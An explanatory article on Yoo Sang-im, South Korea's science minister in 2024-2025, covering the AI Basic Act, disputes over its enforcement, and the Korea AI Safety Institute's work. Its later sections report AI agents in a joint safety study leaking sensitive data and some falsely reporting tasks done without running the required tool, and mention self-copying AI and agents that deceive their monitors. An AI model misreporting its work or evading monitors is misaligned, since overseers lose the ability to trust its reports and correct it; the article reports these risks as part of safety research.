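# Yoo Sang-im, South Korea's science minister in 2024–2025, on AI law, AI safety and AI competition

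## Yoo Sang-im, his ministry and the AI Basic Act

Yoo Sang-im (유상임, born 10 October 1959) is a South Korean materials scientist who served as Minister of Science and ICT from 16 August 2024 to 16 July 2025. He belonged to no political party and had spent most of his career as a university professor. During his term, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence, and a state institute opened to research AI risks. His ministry had to both promote and regulate the Korean AI industry, and much of what he argued about AI concerned how to balance the two.

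### From superconductors to the cabinet

Yoo took his first two degrees in inorganic materials engineering at Seoul National University, then a doctorate in materials science and engineering at Iowa State University in 1992. His Seoul National University faculty page, *Yoo, Sang-Im*, lists "Ames Laboratory, U.S.A." for 1992–93. This is a US Department of Energy laboratory on the Iowa State campus that specialises in materials. Some biographies instead place him at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, probably because they confused the two names. He then spent five years at research institutes in Japan, the last three at the Railway Technical Research Institute, and became a professor at Seoul National University in 1998.

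He mainly studies high-temperature superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance at temperatures that are very cold but much easier to reach than the temperatures older superconductors need. He has worked especially on coated conductors, which are thin superconducting films on a flexible base, with uses in power cables, motors, transformers and magnetic resonance imaging. He has also worked on magnetic materials and thin-film solar cells. His faculty page lists 22 patents and 150 journal papers. He has been president of two Korean learned societies, one for ceramics and one for applied superconductivity, according to his laboratory's page at Seoul National University. Neither page lists AI among his research interests.

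President Yoon Suk Yeol nominated Yoo in July 2024. As nominee, Yoo talked mainly about research policy, saying he felt a heavy responsibility to reform the country's research and development system so that it could lead in advanced technology. As minister, he was also responsible for AI policy. At the National Assembly's annual audit of the ministry on 8 October 2024, Kim Jang-gyeom, a ruling-party member, pointed out that large technology companies were choosing Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand for new AI infrastructure. Yoo answered that data centres do very little harm and that the government should work on how the public sees them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2024 National Audit* (2024).

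### What the ministry controls

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) is responsible for research, telecommunications and AI policy. Its hold on research is older than the AI Basic Act. As ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) explains, a 2020 law on national research and development already put the ministry in charge of the legal and managerial framework for state-funded research. (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a US think tank. It likes the Act's industrial policy and wants most of its binding duties rewritten or removed, so its account is more reliable on what the articles contain than on whether they are wise.)

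The AI Basic Act also makes the ministry responsible for drafting the national AI plan, running a central platform for training data, training specialists and recruiting them from abroad, and publishing ethical principles. The ministry receives safety reports from the developers of the largest models, decides on request whether a system falls into the Act's most heavily regulated category, and investigates suspected violations. The minister may therefore have to order an AI company to change its product while also funding its research.

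The National AI Committee ranks above the ministry on strategy. The president chairs it, and most of its members come from the private sector. Yoon presided over its first meeting on 26 September 2024 (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors*, 2024), and the Act later gave it a statutory basis. The national plan needs the committee's approval. Under Article 8, when the committee recommends changing a law or a system, the ministry concerned must draw up a plan to do so. ITIF objects that this creates "a de facto master regulator" without the expertise of the health, finance or transport authorities. The committee's subcommittees also help review the government's AI budget, which ITIF puts at 10.1 trillion won for 2026, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025.

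### Eleven months in office

Yoo's term coincided with the worst political crisis in South Korea since the country became a democracy in the late 1980s:

- 16 August 2024: Yoo takes office.
- 3 December 2024: Yoon declares martial law. The National Assembly votes within hours to end it, and on 14 December it impeaches him, which suspends him from office.
- 26 December 2024: the Assembly passes the AI Basic Act.
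- 4 April 2025: the Constitutional Court removes Yoon.
- 3 June 2025: Lee Jae Myung, from the main opposition party, wins the presidential election.
- 17 July 2025: Bae Kyung-hoon succeeds Yoo.

Yoo served more than half of his term without the president who had chosen him. Yoo's successor, Bae, headed LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, when Lee's government nominated him in June, as The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyung Hoon* reported. Yoo's government had aimed to make Korea one of the top three AI nations, and Bae repeated that aim on his first day, according to Financial News' *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated* (2025).

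The crisis hardly slowed the bill. The Assembly's science committee had approved it on 26 November, a week before martial law was declared. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December, three days after the impeachment, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. In *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, Kyoungjin Choi describes the support as overwhelming and bipartisan.

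One reason is that the ruling party and the opposition had both proposed versions of the Act. OECD.AI's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the first proposal to July 2020, under an earlier president and Assembly. The version that passed merged 19 bills. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the bill's passage by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. Yoon was suspended, and the acting president did not veto the bill. It was promulgated as Act No. 20676 on 21 January 2025 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025), which is why some English sources date its passage to January. The Act came into force on 22 January 2026.

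Yoo welcomed the vote in a press release from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024). He argued that the Act would relieve companies of uncertainty and help bring about large investments by business and the state. He named only economic benefits in it, though the release also describes the Act's provisions on risk. He called enactment "not the end but the beginning" (translated in The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*, 2024) and promised to move quickly on the lower-level rules and a national computing centre for AI.

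### What a basic act does

A basic act (기본법, *gibonbeop*) lays down the aims, institutions and general duties for a whole field of policy. Translators also write "framework act", as the state's translation guidelines recommend, and both English names refer to the same law. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양 2025), an article on the Act and social security, Yang Seung-yeop writes that such laws outline the direction of industrial development and regulation. He sees two models for AI law, a European one that stresses fundamental rights and an American one centred on promoting industry, and he thinks the Korean Act mixes them with somewhat more weight on industry. The division of the Act's 43 articles is consistent with his view. Fourteen deal with developing the technology and supporting the industry (Articles 13 to 26) and ten with ethics and trust (Articles 27 to 36), and only the last six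 of those ten contain the main duties on companies.

The Act leaves details to an enforcement decree, which is a presidential decree that the ministry drafts and the Assembly does not vote on, and to ministerial notices and guidelines below it. Article 32 of the Act, for example, requires safety measures for AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The decree sets that amount, and a ministerial notice explains how to carry out the measures, so a company needs all three to know what to do. The notice was still a draft in August 2026, twenty months after the Act passed. That month, the software industry's association, BSA, commented on the draft, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), and asked the ministry to hold it back until work on refining the Act was complete.

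When Yoo's ministry began drafting the decree in 2025, much of what the Act would mean in practice was still undecided. The main dispute of his last months in office was over how strict to make the decree.

### Scope, planning and support for industry

Article 1, in the English translation published as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), names the protection of human rights and dignity, a better quality of life and stronger national competitiveness as the purposes of the law. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

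Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, which brings in foreign AI companies. It also contains an exclusion for defence and national security. According to a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, the exclusion covers only AI that is used solely for those purposes and is of a kind specified by presidential decree. A system used by both the army and a hospital would not qualify.

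Article 6 requires the minister to draw up and carry out an AI plan every three years, after hearing from other ministries and local governments and with the committee's approval. OECD.AI's English summary uses "may", but the Korean verb (하여야 한다) expresses an obligation. The plan covers matters such as talent, ethics, investment priorities and the social changes that AI may bring. The first one appeared in February 2026, after Yoo had left, as the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the "Korea AI Action Plan". It runs to 2028 and has twelve strategic areas, from computing infrastructure and home-grown models to defence, culture and regulatory reform.

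The articles on industry mostly authorise the government to spend money or require it to adopt supportive policies. They cover research, technical standards, training data, help for firms that want to adopt AI, start-ups, recruitment from abroad, regional clusters, test sites and data centres. Article 17 gives small and medium-sized firms priority in this support. ITIF objects that large firms make most of the investment and have the reach to export.

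### High-impact AI and the duties on companies

The Act's central regulatory category is high-impact AI. Article 2 sets two conditions, and a system must meet both. It must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and its use must fall in one of the areas on a list:

- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- health care and medical devices
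- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- decisions with a large effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

The list's last clause lets a presidential decree add areas. A recipe chatbot meets neither condition, but a program that ranks job applicants probably meets both, although the word "significantly" is open to interpretation.

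Articles 31 to 36 assign the duties. The table draws on Shin & Kim's summary for the Act and on ITIF for the draft decree that the ministry issued in September 2025, under Bae.

| Article | Duty under the Act | Detail in the September 2025 draft decree |
|---|---|---|
| 31, transparency | Tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI; mark generated output; disclose deepfakes | Invisible watermarks can suffice for some output; purely internal business use is exempt |
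| 32, safety | For very large systems, identify and reduce risks over the whole life of the system, monitor for incidents, report the results to the minister | Applies from 10^26 floating-point operations of training computation |
| 33, confirmation | Check in advance whether a system is high-impact; the company may ask the minister to confirm | The ministry answers within 30 days, longer in complex cases |
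| 34, high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep humans in oversight, keep records | Publish the main measures, apart from trade secrets; keep records for five years |
| 35, impact assessment | Try to assess effects on fundamental rights beforehand | In-house or outside assessors may do it |
| 36, foreign companies | Above a certain size, appoint a representative in Korea | One trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won from AI services, or a million daily Korean users; also any firm under a corrective order after a serious safety incident |

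Article 32 applies to systems based on how much computation went into training them, whatever their purpose, while Article 34 applies based on where people use them. A very large general-purpose model can therefore fall under Article 32 alone, and a small loan-screening program under Article 34 alone. Article 35 is weaker than both, since companies need only "endeavor" to make the assessment, in Shin & Kim's translation. They have an incentive to do so, however, because public bodies must give preference to high-impact products that have been assessed. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the Korean Act bans no type of AI outright.

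### Investigations and fines

Enforcement depends on Article 40, which lets the minister open a fact-finding investigation after discovering or suspecting a breach of the duties on transparency, safety or high-impact AI, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. The ministry can then demand data, inspect a company's premises and, if it confirms a breach, order the company to correct it. Many Korean firms feared this article more than the fines.

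The Act's fines are small, with a maximum of 30 million won (roughly US$20,000). Article 43 allows them for only three failures: not telling users in advance that a service runs on AI, not appointing a Korean representative, and not obeying an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry could therefore fine a developer that ignored the safety duties in Article 32 only if it first investigated and issued an order, and the developer then disobeyed. In November 2025 the ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The Act's only criminal penalty, in Article 42, protects companies. Anyone who leaks a business secret learned while carrying out duties under the Act risks a fine, again with a maximum of 30 million won, or a prison term of at most three years.

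The Assembly has amended the law once, at the end of December 2025, before it came into force. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the amendment renamed the presidential committee the National AI Strategy Committee, enlarged its membership and mandate, defined "training data" and gave AI research institutes a legal basis. Some of the changes took effect with the Act in January 2026. Shin & Kim's note on the matching changes to the decree, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), gives 21 July as the date for the rest. The contents list of the amended Act, from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), has three new articles, all in the chapter on promoting the industry. One supports spending on AI products and services, and the other two concern research institutes.

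## How strictly the AI Basic Act should regulate

Yoo wanted the Assembly to pass a general law on AI quickly and leave the hardest questions to later laws. He also wanted the enforcement decree to burden companies as little as possible. He made this case piecemeal in speeches, committee answers and press briefings between December 2024 and April 2025.

The strongest case for a light framework law starts with investment, since companies hesitate to invest while they do not know what the law will require. By late 2024 lawmakers had been proposing AI bills for more than four years, and the bill might have taken several more if the Assembly had first had to settle military AI and copyright. A framework law avoids that delay, because parties that disagree about copyright can still agree on a national plan and a few basic duties. A decree that starts too light is also easier to correct than one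 that starts too strict, because the government can tighten a decree without a vote in the Assembly, but a company that has given up a project or moved it abroad may not bring it back. Korea was poorly placed to absorb such losses. In a survey that the ministry cited in February 2025, Korean AI technology was 1.3 years behind that of the United States, while Europe was 1.0 years behind and China 0.9, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* (2025).

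The argument depends on somebody writing the later laws and on later ministers sharing Yoo's preference for light rules, neither of which he controlled.

On 11 December 2024, eight days after Yoon declared martial law, the bill was stuck in the Assembly. Yoo told reporters in Seoul that the country needed it soon and asked for their support (The Asia Business Daily, *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim*, 2024). He expected it to pass soon because only the Legislation and Judiciary Committee still had to approve it before the final vote.

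### Objections in committee

When that committee met on 17 December, its members agreed that the law should pass promptly, but some objected to its contents. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* (2024) reports the exchanges.

Kim Yong-min, of the opposition Democratic Party, attacked the bill's exclusion for defence and national security. The bill left the scope of the exclusion to a presidential decree, and Kim thought this would let the government exclude almost anything. He brought up the tracking of lawmakers' locations during the martial law crisis two weeks earlier, and asked whether the government could use AI that way. Yoo answered that the bill should go ahead as a basic law and that the Assembly could pass a new law on defence if needed. Kim then proposed counting defence AI as high-impact AI. Yoo again said that matters needing their own law should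 get one later.

Yoo's answer did not address Kim Yong-min's main objection, that the president's own government would decide which of its systems the law exempted. Under the bill, it would keep that power until a defence law existed, and almost two years later there was still none. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for AI legislation. Under these, the government will first consider a separate law for defence and security, because the Act excludes them. Yoo had suggested a follow-up law of this kind.

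Park Jun-tae of the ruling People Power Party objected to the power to investigate companies in Article 40. He said the merged bill contained investigative powers that were not in the original text, and that this was a bad way to legislate. The newspaper reported no reply from Yoo, but he spoke to reporters about the subject six days later.

The last request came from inside the government. Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed the culture ministry's copyright bureau, wanted the article on transparency to require developers of generative AI to disclose a list of their training data, which would help writers and artists find out whether a company had used their work. Kim Hyun, another Democratic Party member, called the idea unacceptable and unnecessary, because special provisions in other laws take precedence over the AI Basic Act. Yoo said that Han Duck-soo, the acting president, had settled the matter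 that morning and that Jeong seemed to have bypassed her superiors. He did not discuss whether disclosure was a good idea.

The committee approved the bill the same day. On 19 December Yoo said at an awards ceremony that the bill balanced industry growth with trust (The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Yusangim* (2024)). A week later 260 members voted for it, one voted against and three abstained.

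### A complaint against an AI company

Three days before that vote, Yoo gave a year-end briefing to reporters in Sejong. Article 40 had become controversial because a complaint alone could trigger an investigation. Yoo promised a decree based on minimal regulation and said that the ministry would not investigate every complaint. He argued that many complaints are malicious and that investigating each one could seriously harm companies. He also hoped that rules "neither excessive nor insufficient" would become a global standard, since the United States and Japan had no AI law yet. The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Yusangim of MSIT* (2024) quotes him as saying that Korea could become the world's number one in AI law.

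Suppose a start-up sells loan-screening software to banks, and a rival complains to the ministry that the start-up does not keep the records that Article 34 requires. The complaint alone allows officials to demand data, visit the start-up's offices and go through its books, without first finding the complaint plausible. If the records are missing, the minister can order the start-up to keep them, and can fine it only if it disobeys. If the complaint is false, the start-up is not fined, but it has still lost working time and had to open its documents to officials.

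Yoo's promise was compatible with the Act, because Article 40 allows the ministry to investigate but does not require it to. The promise offers the start-up little protection, however, because a remark at a press briefing does not change the law, and a later minister could use the same discretion to investigate every complaint without asking the Assembly first. At a hearing in February 2025, with Yoo present, Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, acknowledged the ministry's assurance that it would use the power sparingly, but still asked the ministry to make sure that it did not infringe companies' rights.

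Other industry groups asked for written limits. ITIF wanted the decree to restrict the ministry to information it strictly needs to check compliance. BSA went further in its December 2025 comments on the draft decree, asking that the ministry be required to have reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred, and to get a court's permission before it inspects a company's premises. Such limits would also bind later ministers, most firmly if the Assembly put them in the Act.

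Yoo's successor has so far been more lenient than Yoo promised to be. For at least the first year, the ministry is generally postponing both investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In 2026, the ministry would probably leave the start-up alone. Once that period ends, a complaint will again be enough to start an investigation unless the rules have changed.

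### Too heavy or too light

Five days after the vote, the research arm of Park's association published a paper whose title called the Act a promotion law that blocks industry. It complained mainly that the Act was too vague for developers at an early stage to tell whether a product would "significantly" affect someone's rights, and so which duties to prepare for. It also argued that risk assessments and advance checks would delay launches, and that other Korean laws set a higher bar for investigations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development* (2024). At the February hearing, Park asked the government to apply the supportive articles first and phase in the duties after two or three years. Kyoungjin Choi, the law professor, agreed there that the problem was uncertain terms such as "significant impact".

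ITIF objects more broadly that the Act's definition of an AI system is loose enough to include statistical models in spreadsheets, and that the Act makes companies document their procedures when it should test how well their systems perform. BSA urged the ministry to suspend Articles 31 to 36. One lawmaker proposed waiting until January 2029, as Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) recounts in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a review for the Stimson Center, a US think tank. She also cites a December 2025 survey, from a month before the Act came into force, in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply.

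All these groups represent companies that would bear the costs, and a survey of how ready start-ups feel is weak evidence of what compliance costs them. The complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss because people who want stronger protection make it too. According to Lee, South Korea's human rights commission warned that the unclear decree would probably leave gaps and loopholes. When a category is unclear, cautious start-ups have to do work that the law may not require, and less scrupulous companies can argue that they don't have to do anything.

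Civil society groups also object that the Act does little for the people whom AI harms. Lee's example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The Act would require a label on such an image, with a fine of at most 30 million won if the label were missing, but would do nothing for the person in the picture. Lee wants the government to phase in enforcement and raise the penalties, and points out that the maximum fine under the European Union's AI Act is 35 million euros.

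But the Grok case partly supports Yoo. A separate South Korean law on sexual violence already sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for making sexual deepfakes with intent to distribute them, far heavier than any penalty in the AI Basic Act. Another law bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. Specific laws can deal with harms like these, as Yoo said they should. His approach is much weaker where no such law exists, as with military AI.

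Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, criticized the light approach most harshly. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025), his opinion piece on the September 2025 draft decree for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the framework "largely an empty shell". The ministry could have used the decree to add areas to the list of high-impact AI, but chose not to. It set the computing threshold for safety duties at ten times the European figure, so very few models would reach it. A company using someone else's AI system would need no separate measures if the developer had already met its duties. With fines postponed as well, Min expected real oversight to come from South Korea's data protection law, which a strong agency enforces.

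Min was too pessimistic in expecting a grace period of several years for the fines, as the ministry has so far committed to at least one year. His other points concern deliberate choices by the ministry, and a supporter of minimal regulation could accept nearly all of them as a description of the policy.

### Who wrote the decree

Yoo had less to do with the decree than his pledges suggest. In early April 2025, days after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, the minister repeated that the decree would keep restrictions to a minimum, and his ministry planned to meet interested groups that week. The journalist Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported this for the news service MLex in *South Korea's AI decrees to have minimum regulations, minister reaffirms*. The ministry meant to publish a draft by the end of June, but none had come out when Yoo left office in mid-July.

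The thresholds, exemptions and grace period therefore all came out under Bae, whose ministry released the first draft of the decree on 8 September. The formal consultation on an updated draft began on 12 November. On 24 December the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). The ministry promised flexible enforcement but rejected calls to suspend the duties. A company that hides its use of AI from customers in 2026 is thus breaking the law, though it will probably not be fined.

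Bae served a president from the other main party, but his ministry still described its policy as "minimum regulation" in 2026. Yoo's approach outlasted the government that appointed him. His pledge is unlikely to be the main reason, because the Democratic Party had sponsored most of the bills behind the Act and the new government kept the top-three goal.

The amendment the Assembly passed on 30 December 2025 was mostly about support and access. It requires, for instance, that people who have difficulty using AI products get a say in policy. According to Shin & Kim, the proposed matching changes to the decree would include job-seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region in this group. The arguments about high-impact AI and Article 40 continued.

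### The first year in force

Yoo had argued that passing the Act would relieve companies of uncertainty. It settled that Korea would have an AI law, and roughly what kind, but it has been much less successful at making clear what companies must do. By late September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the duty of transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026). Eight months after the Act came into force, and with detailed guidelines already available, companies were still confused about how to label AI output and which systems counted as high-impact.

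Loan assessment is on the Act's list of high-impact areas, but at a seminar in November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won explained how a bank might still avoid the Act's duties, which fall on businesses that provide AI. A bank that builds its own screening system could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the system, and an applicant who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to challenge the result. Kang did not claim that such banks are exempt, but he wanted the law to rule the argument out, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*. Kang also asked whether high-impact AI includes systems that set insurance premiums or trade shares automatically, and how much a score has to influence a human decision-maker before the system counts as high-impact.

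Large companies are unhappy with the same gap for a different reason. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents many of them, sent the ministry 19 requests. The first was to treat AI that companies use only for their own work differently from services they sell. Park Dong-hae (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, notes that the federation asked for this only where the AI is not high-impact. A single amendment could therefore satisfy both sides by exempting an office assistant and covering a bank's loan screening. The federation also wants a company that turns a general office tool into a high-impact service to take over responsibility for the risks. It wants the definition of generative AI to exclude systems that produce only scores or probabilities.

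In March 2026 the ministry set up a group of about 50 people to work on reforming the Act, with separate sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September a smaller group began turning the larger group's discussions into draft articles. An official told Lee Na-yeon (2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*) that the smaller group may write two or more versions of an article where opinion is sharply divided.

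*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (An Se-jun, 2026) describes nine amendment bills that members of the Assembly introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would add AI that assigns work to employees or manages them to the high-impact list, which already covers hiring. Others would loosen the Act, for example by no longer requiring a label on images where AI only corrected the colours. One bill would confirm that developers may use training data that is not personal data. In 2024 the culture ministry raised a separate question, whether developers should have to disclose the training data they used.

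The Act's second amendment, passed in October 2026, also concerned data. It requires training data from government projects to go to a public platform, according to Lee Kyung-tae (2026) in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*.

Under the committee's principles of November 2026, ministries are to clarify existing rules for companies before adding new ones, which is close to what Yoo wanted. He had talked of follow-up laws for hard cases, but the committee prefers to amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws. It took this position because members had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in all four years of the previous Assembly. The main exception to this preference is defence and security. The committee also left room for quick legislation if misuse of AI endangers people's lives or rights and existing law cannot deal with it.

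His hope that Korea would set a global standard has at least one supporter. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, has called Korea's first year under the act, with its stress on guidance over punishment, a reference case for other regulators (Shim Jae-min 2026, in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells AI services and gains from lenient rules, so its praise is weak evidence that other governments will follow.

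The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to finish that month, but has given itself until mid-year, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026). At the end of October it had also not issued two notices explaining how to carry out the duties on high-impact AI and on the largest models. If this work runs late, the ministry will have to extend the grace period or start fining companies under rules it has not finished explaining.

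## What the AI safety institute is for, at home and abroad

The Korea AI Safety Institute is a research body that studies AI risks and tests models. Unlike the Ministry of Science and ICT, it has no power to investigate or fine AI companies. It opened on 27 November 2024, three months into Yoo's term. The AI Basic Act, which passed a month later, also provides for the institute, as the ministry noted at the time.

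### From the Seoul summit to the opening

Yoo inherited the AI safety institute project from his predecessor, Lee Jong-ho. In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the second in a series of international AI meetings that had begun in Britain six months earlier. After the ministers' session on 22 May, Lee announced that Korea would open the institute at the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) in Daejeon.

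The ministers had just agreed to work on measuring AI risks and finding the thresholds beyond which a system is no longer safe. Andrew Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the keynote speech, instead wanted people to distinguish the technology from its applications, since the same language model can power a medical device, a chatbot or a deepfake, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). His view implies that a safety institute should mostly test products. The Korean institute tests products, but it also tests models before anyone builds products on them, which is necessary if some abilities, such as skill at hacking, are dangerous in themselves.

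Yoo's ministry presented the detailed plan to a government committee on 18 October 2024. The institute would have three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology, and an office in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It would start with ten people from ETRI and other institutions and later hire about 20 more, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* (2024). Only eight had arrived by opening day. The Asia Business Daily reported from the ceremony that Britain's institute, a year older, had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won (roughly US$140,000).

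The institute's remit covers three kinds of risk:

- technical limits, such as malfunctions, bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact)
- human misuse, such as deepfakes, hacking and harmful information
- loss of control, which includes AI that copies itself, AI weapons and superintelligence

That September, Yoo Jae-heung, Noh Jae-won and colleagues at the state-funded Software Policy & Research Institute had already sorted the risks in much the same way.

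On opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies also formed a consortium around the institute. They include the internet firms Naver and Kakao and the telecoms company KT. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* (2024) lists safety frameworks, policy research and technical cooperation as their joint work. The institute had three times as many partners as staff, and some of those partners make the models it would have to test.

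### Whom the institute serves

In the ministry's English release on the opening, Yoo called AI safety "a prerequisite for sustainable AI development" and hoped that the institute would become a hub for the Asia-Pacific region. In his view, the industry cannot keep growing without safety, presumably because people will stop using AI that they do not trust.

Kim Myuhng-joo, the information security professor who became the institute's first director, promised that it would support Korean AI companies and not act as a regulator. A week earlier, in San Francisco, he had asked European officials whether Korean firms that comply with Korean law could be exempt from some European rules, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024).

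Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, sent a message for the opening. He named three tasks for the institute, none of which concerned companies' sales abroad: improving risk assessment methods with industry, helping to develop safety requirements, and working with other countries towards common standards.

These aims are compatible as long as a safer product is also easier to sell. They conflict when a test shows that a Korean model is more dangerous than its foreign rivals. Putting safety first would mean publishing that result, but the aim of helping Korean companies abroad would give the institute a reason to withhold it.

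### What it can do without powers

The institute can do most about technical limits. A company usually wants to know about faults that would drive customers away, so it has a reason to allow testing and act on the results. Kakao let the institute and a Korean telecoms standards body test its model Kanana, and the National Assembly had the institute help assess AI before using it. Local testing is useful because a model that is safe in English can be less safe in Korean.

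The institute's most detailed published work is also about technical limits. In June 2026 it released a joint report with its Singaporean counterpart on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. The two institutes studied whether agents leak data while following ordinary instructions. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* that some agents misjudged the situation and looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information. Agents that performed their tasks well did not reliably protect data, and some reported finishing a task without running the tool it required. A company that chose its agent by task performance alone could easily miss both faults.

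Misuse is harder for the institute to address, because people who make deepfakes or plan cyberattacks do not seek its advice. The institute can develop ways to detect deepfakes, which it demonstrated to Bae, Yoo's successor, in October 2025 (The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Visits AI Safety Research Institute*). It can also test whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons, and whether users can get around its safeguards. But it depends on developers to fix their models, platforms to remove deepfakes and the police to find the people who made them.

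In an interview with Kim Dong-won (2026), *AI 위험은 이제 시작*, Kim gave the example of smart glasses that look like ordinary ones and could let a candidate cheat in the university entrance exam. Banning the products that invigilators already know about does not help much, since the same camera and transmitter fit into other objects. To learn of new harms sooner, the institute plans to open a website in early 2027 where the public can report them. It will give people information or refer them to the responsible agency. In November 2026 the ministry and the institute also recruited 80 volunteers to report errors and dangers, which the institute checks and passes on to the companies.

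For loss of control, the institute can watch how an agent behaves in a simulated environment and recommend precautions. Kim wants a person to approve any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. He also wants a second AI system to monitor agents at work, and logs that show whether a mistake was the user's or the agent's. These precautions are sensible for the agents that companies use now, but they would do less against a system that is good at deceiving its monitors, and a developer can ignore them. The institute's list also includes AI weapons, but the AI Basic Act excludes AI used solely for defence, so the ministry could not use the Act to follow up a warning about them.

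Kim told the interviewer that the institute does not license or stop model releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide. It also cannot require companies to show it a model before release. He said companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to test their models, and he hopes to secure it through diplomacy and new rules.

The institute therefore has the least influence over cases that could cause the most harm. If a chatbot gives wrong answers, much of the harm falls on the company that made it, so the company will probably cooperate with the institute. If an AI agent damages somebody else's systems, most of the harm falls on people who never chose to use it, so the developer has less reason to delay a release.

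The best defence of the arrangement is that companies talk more openly to a body that cannot punish them. The British government did not set up its institute as a regulator either, and Kim considers that institute the most advanced in the world at evaluation. The Korean institute could keep its cooperative role even if the law gave it a right to test the largest models before release, as long as the law left any decision, including any penalty, to the ministry.

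### Tests, staff and independence

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it listed the models and the kinds of test it had run, but did not publish the results. Lee Na-yeon writes that this secrecy led some people to question what the institute was achieving. Her industry sources suspected that it did not want to reveal how far foreign models were ahead of Korean ones, including those from the ministry's own project to develop home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on).

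Whether or not they are right, the institute has a conflict of interest. It belongs to ETRI, which answers to the ministry, and it has carried out the safety tests for the ministry's project, where a bad result would embarrass the ministry.

In June 2026 Kim promised to publish as much as possible, unless the company concerned refuses. He said some models might stay anonymous, as in the joint report with Singapore. This is a large improvement on a bare list, but it gives companies a veto. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed a stricter standard, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which outside evaluators keep full editorial control. The letter is about evaluators who work inside AI companies, but the reason for the condition applies equally to a state institute. If companies can block bad results, the published results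 will make models look better than they are. The institute could reduce this distortion by naming every company that refuses.

The institute is also short of staff and money. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports figures that Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained mostly from the ministry and the institute in September 2026.

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget, billion won |
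|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical | not given | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, 200 in the long run | over 80 |
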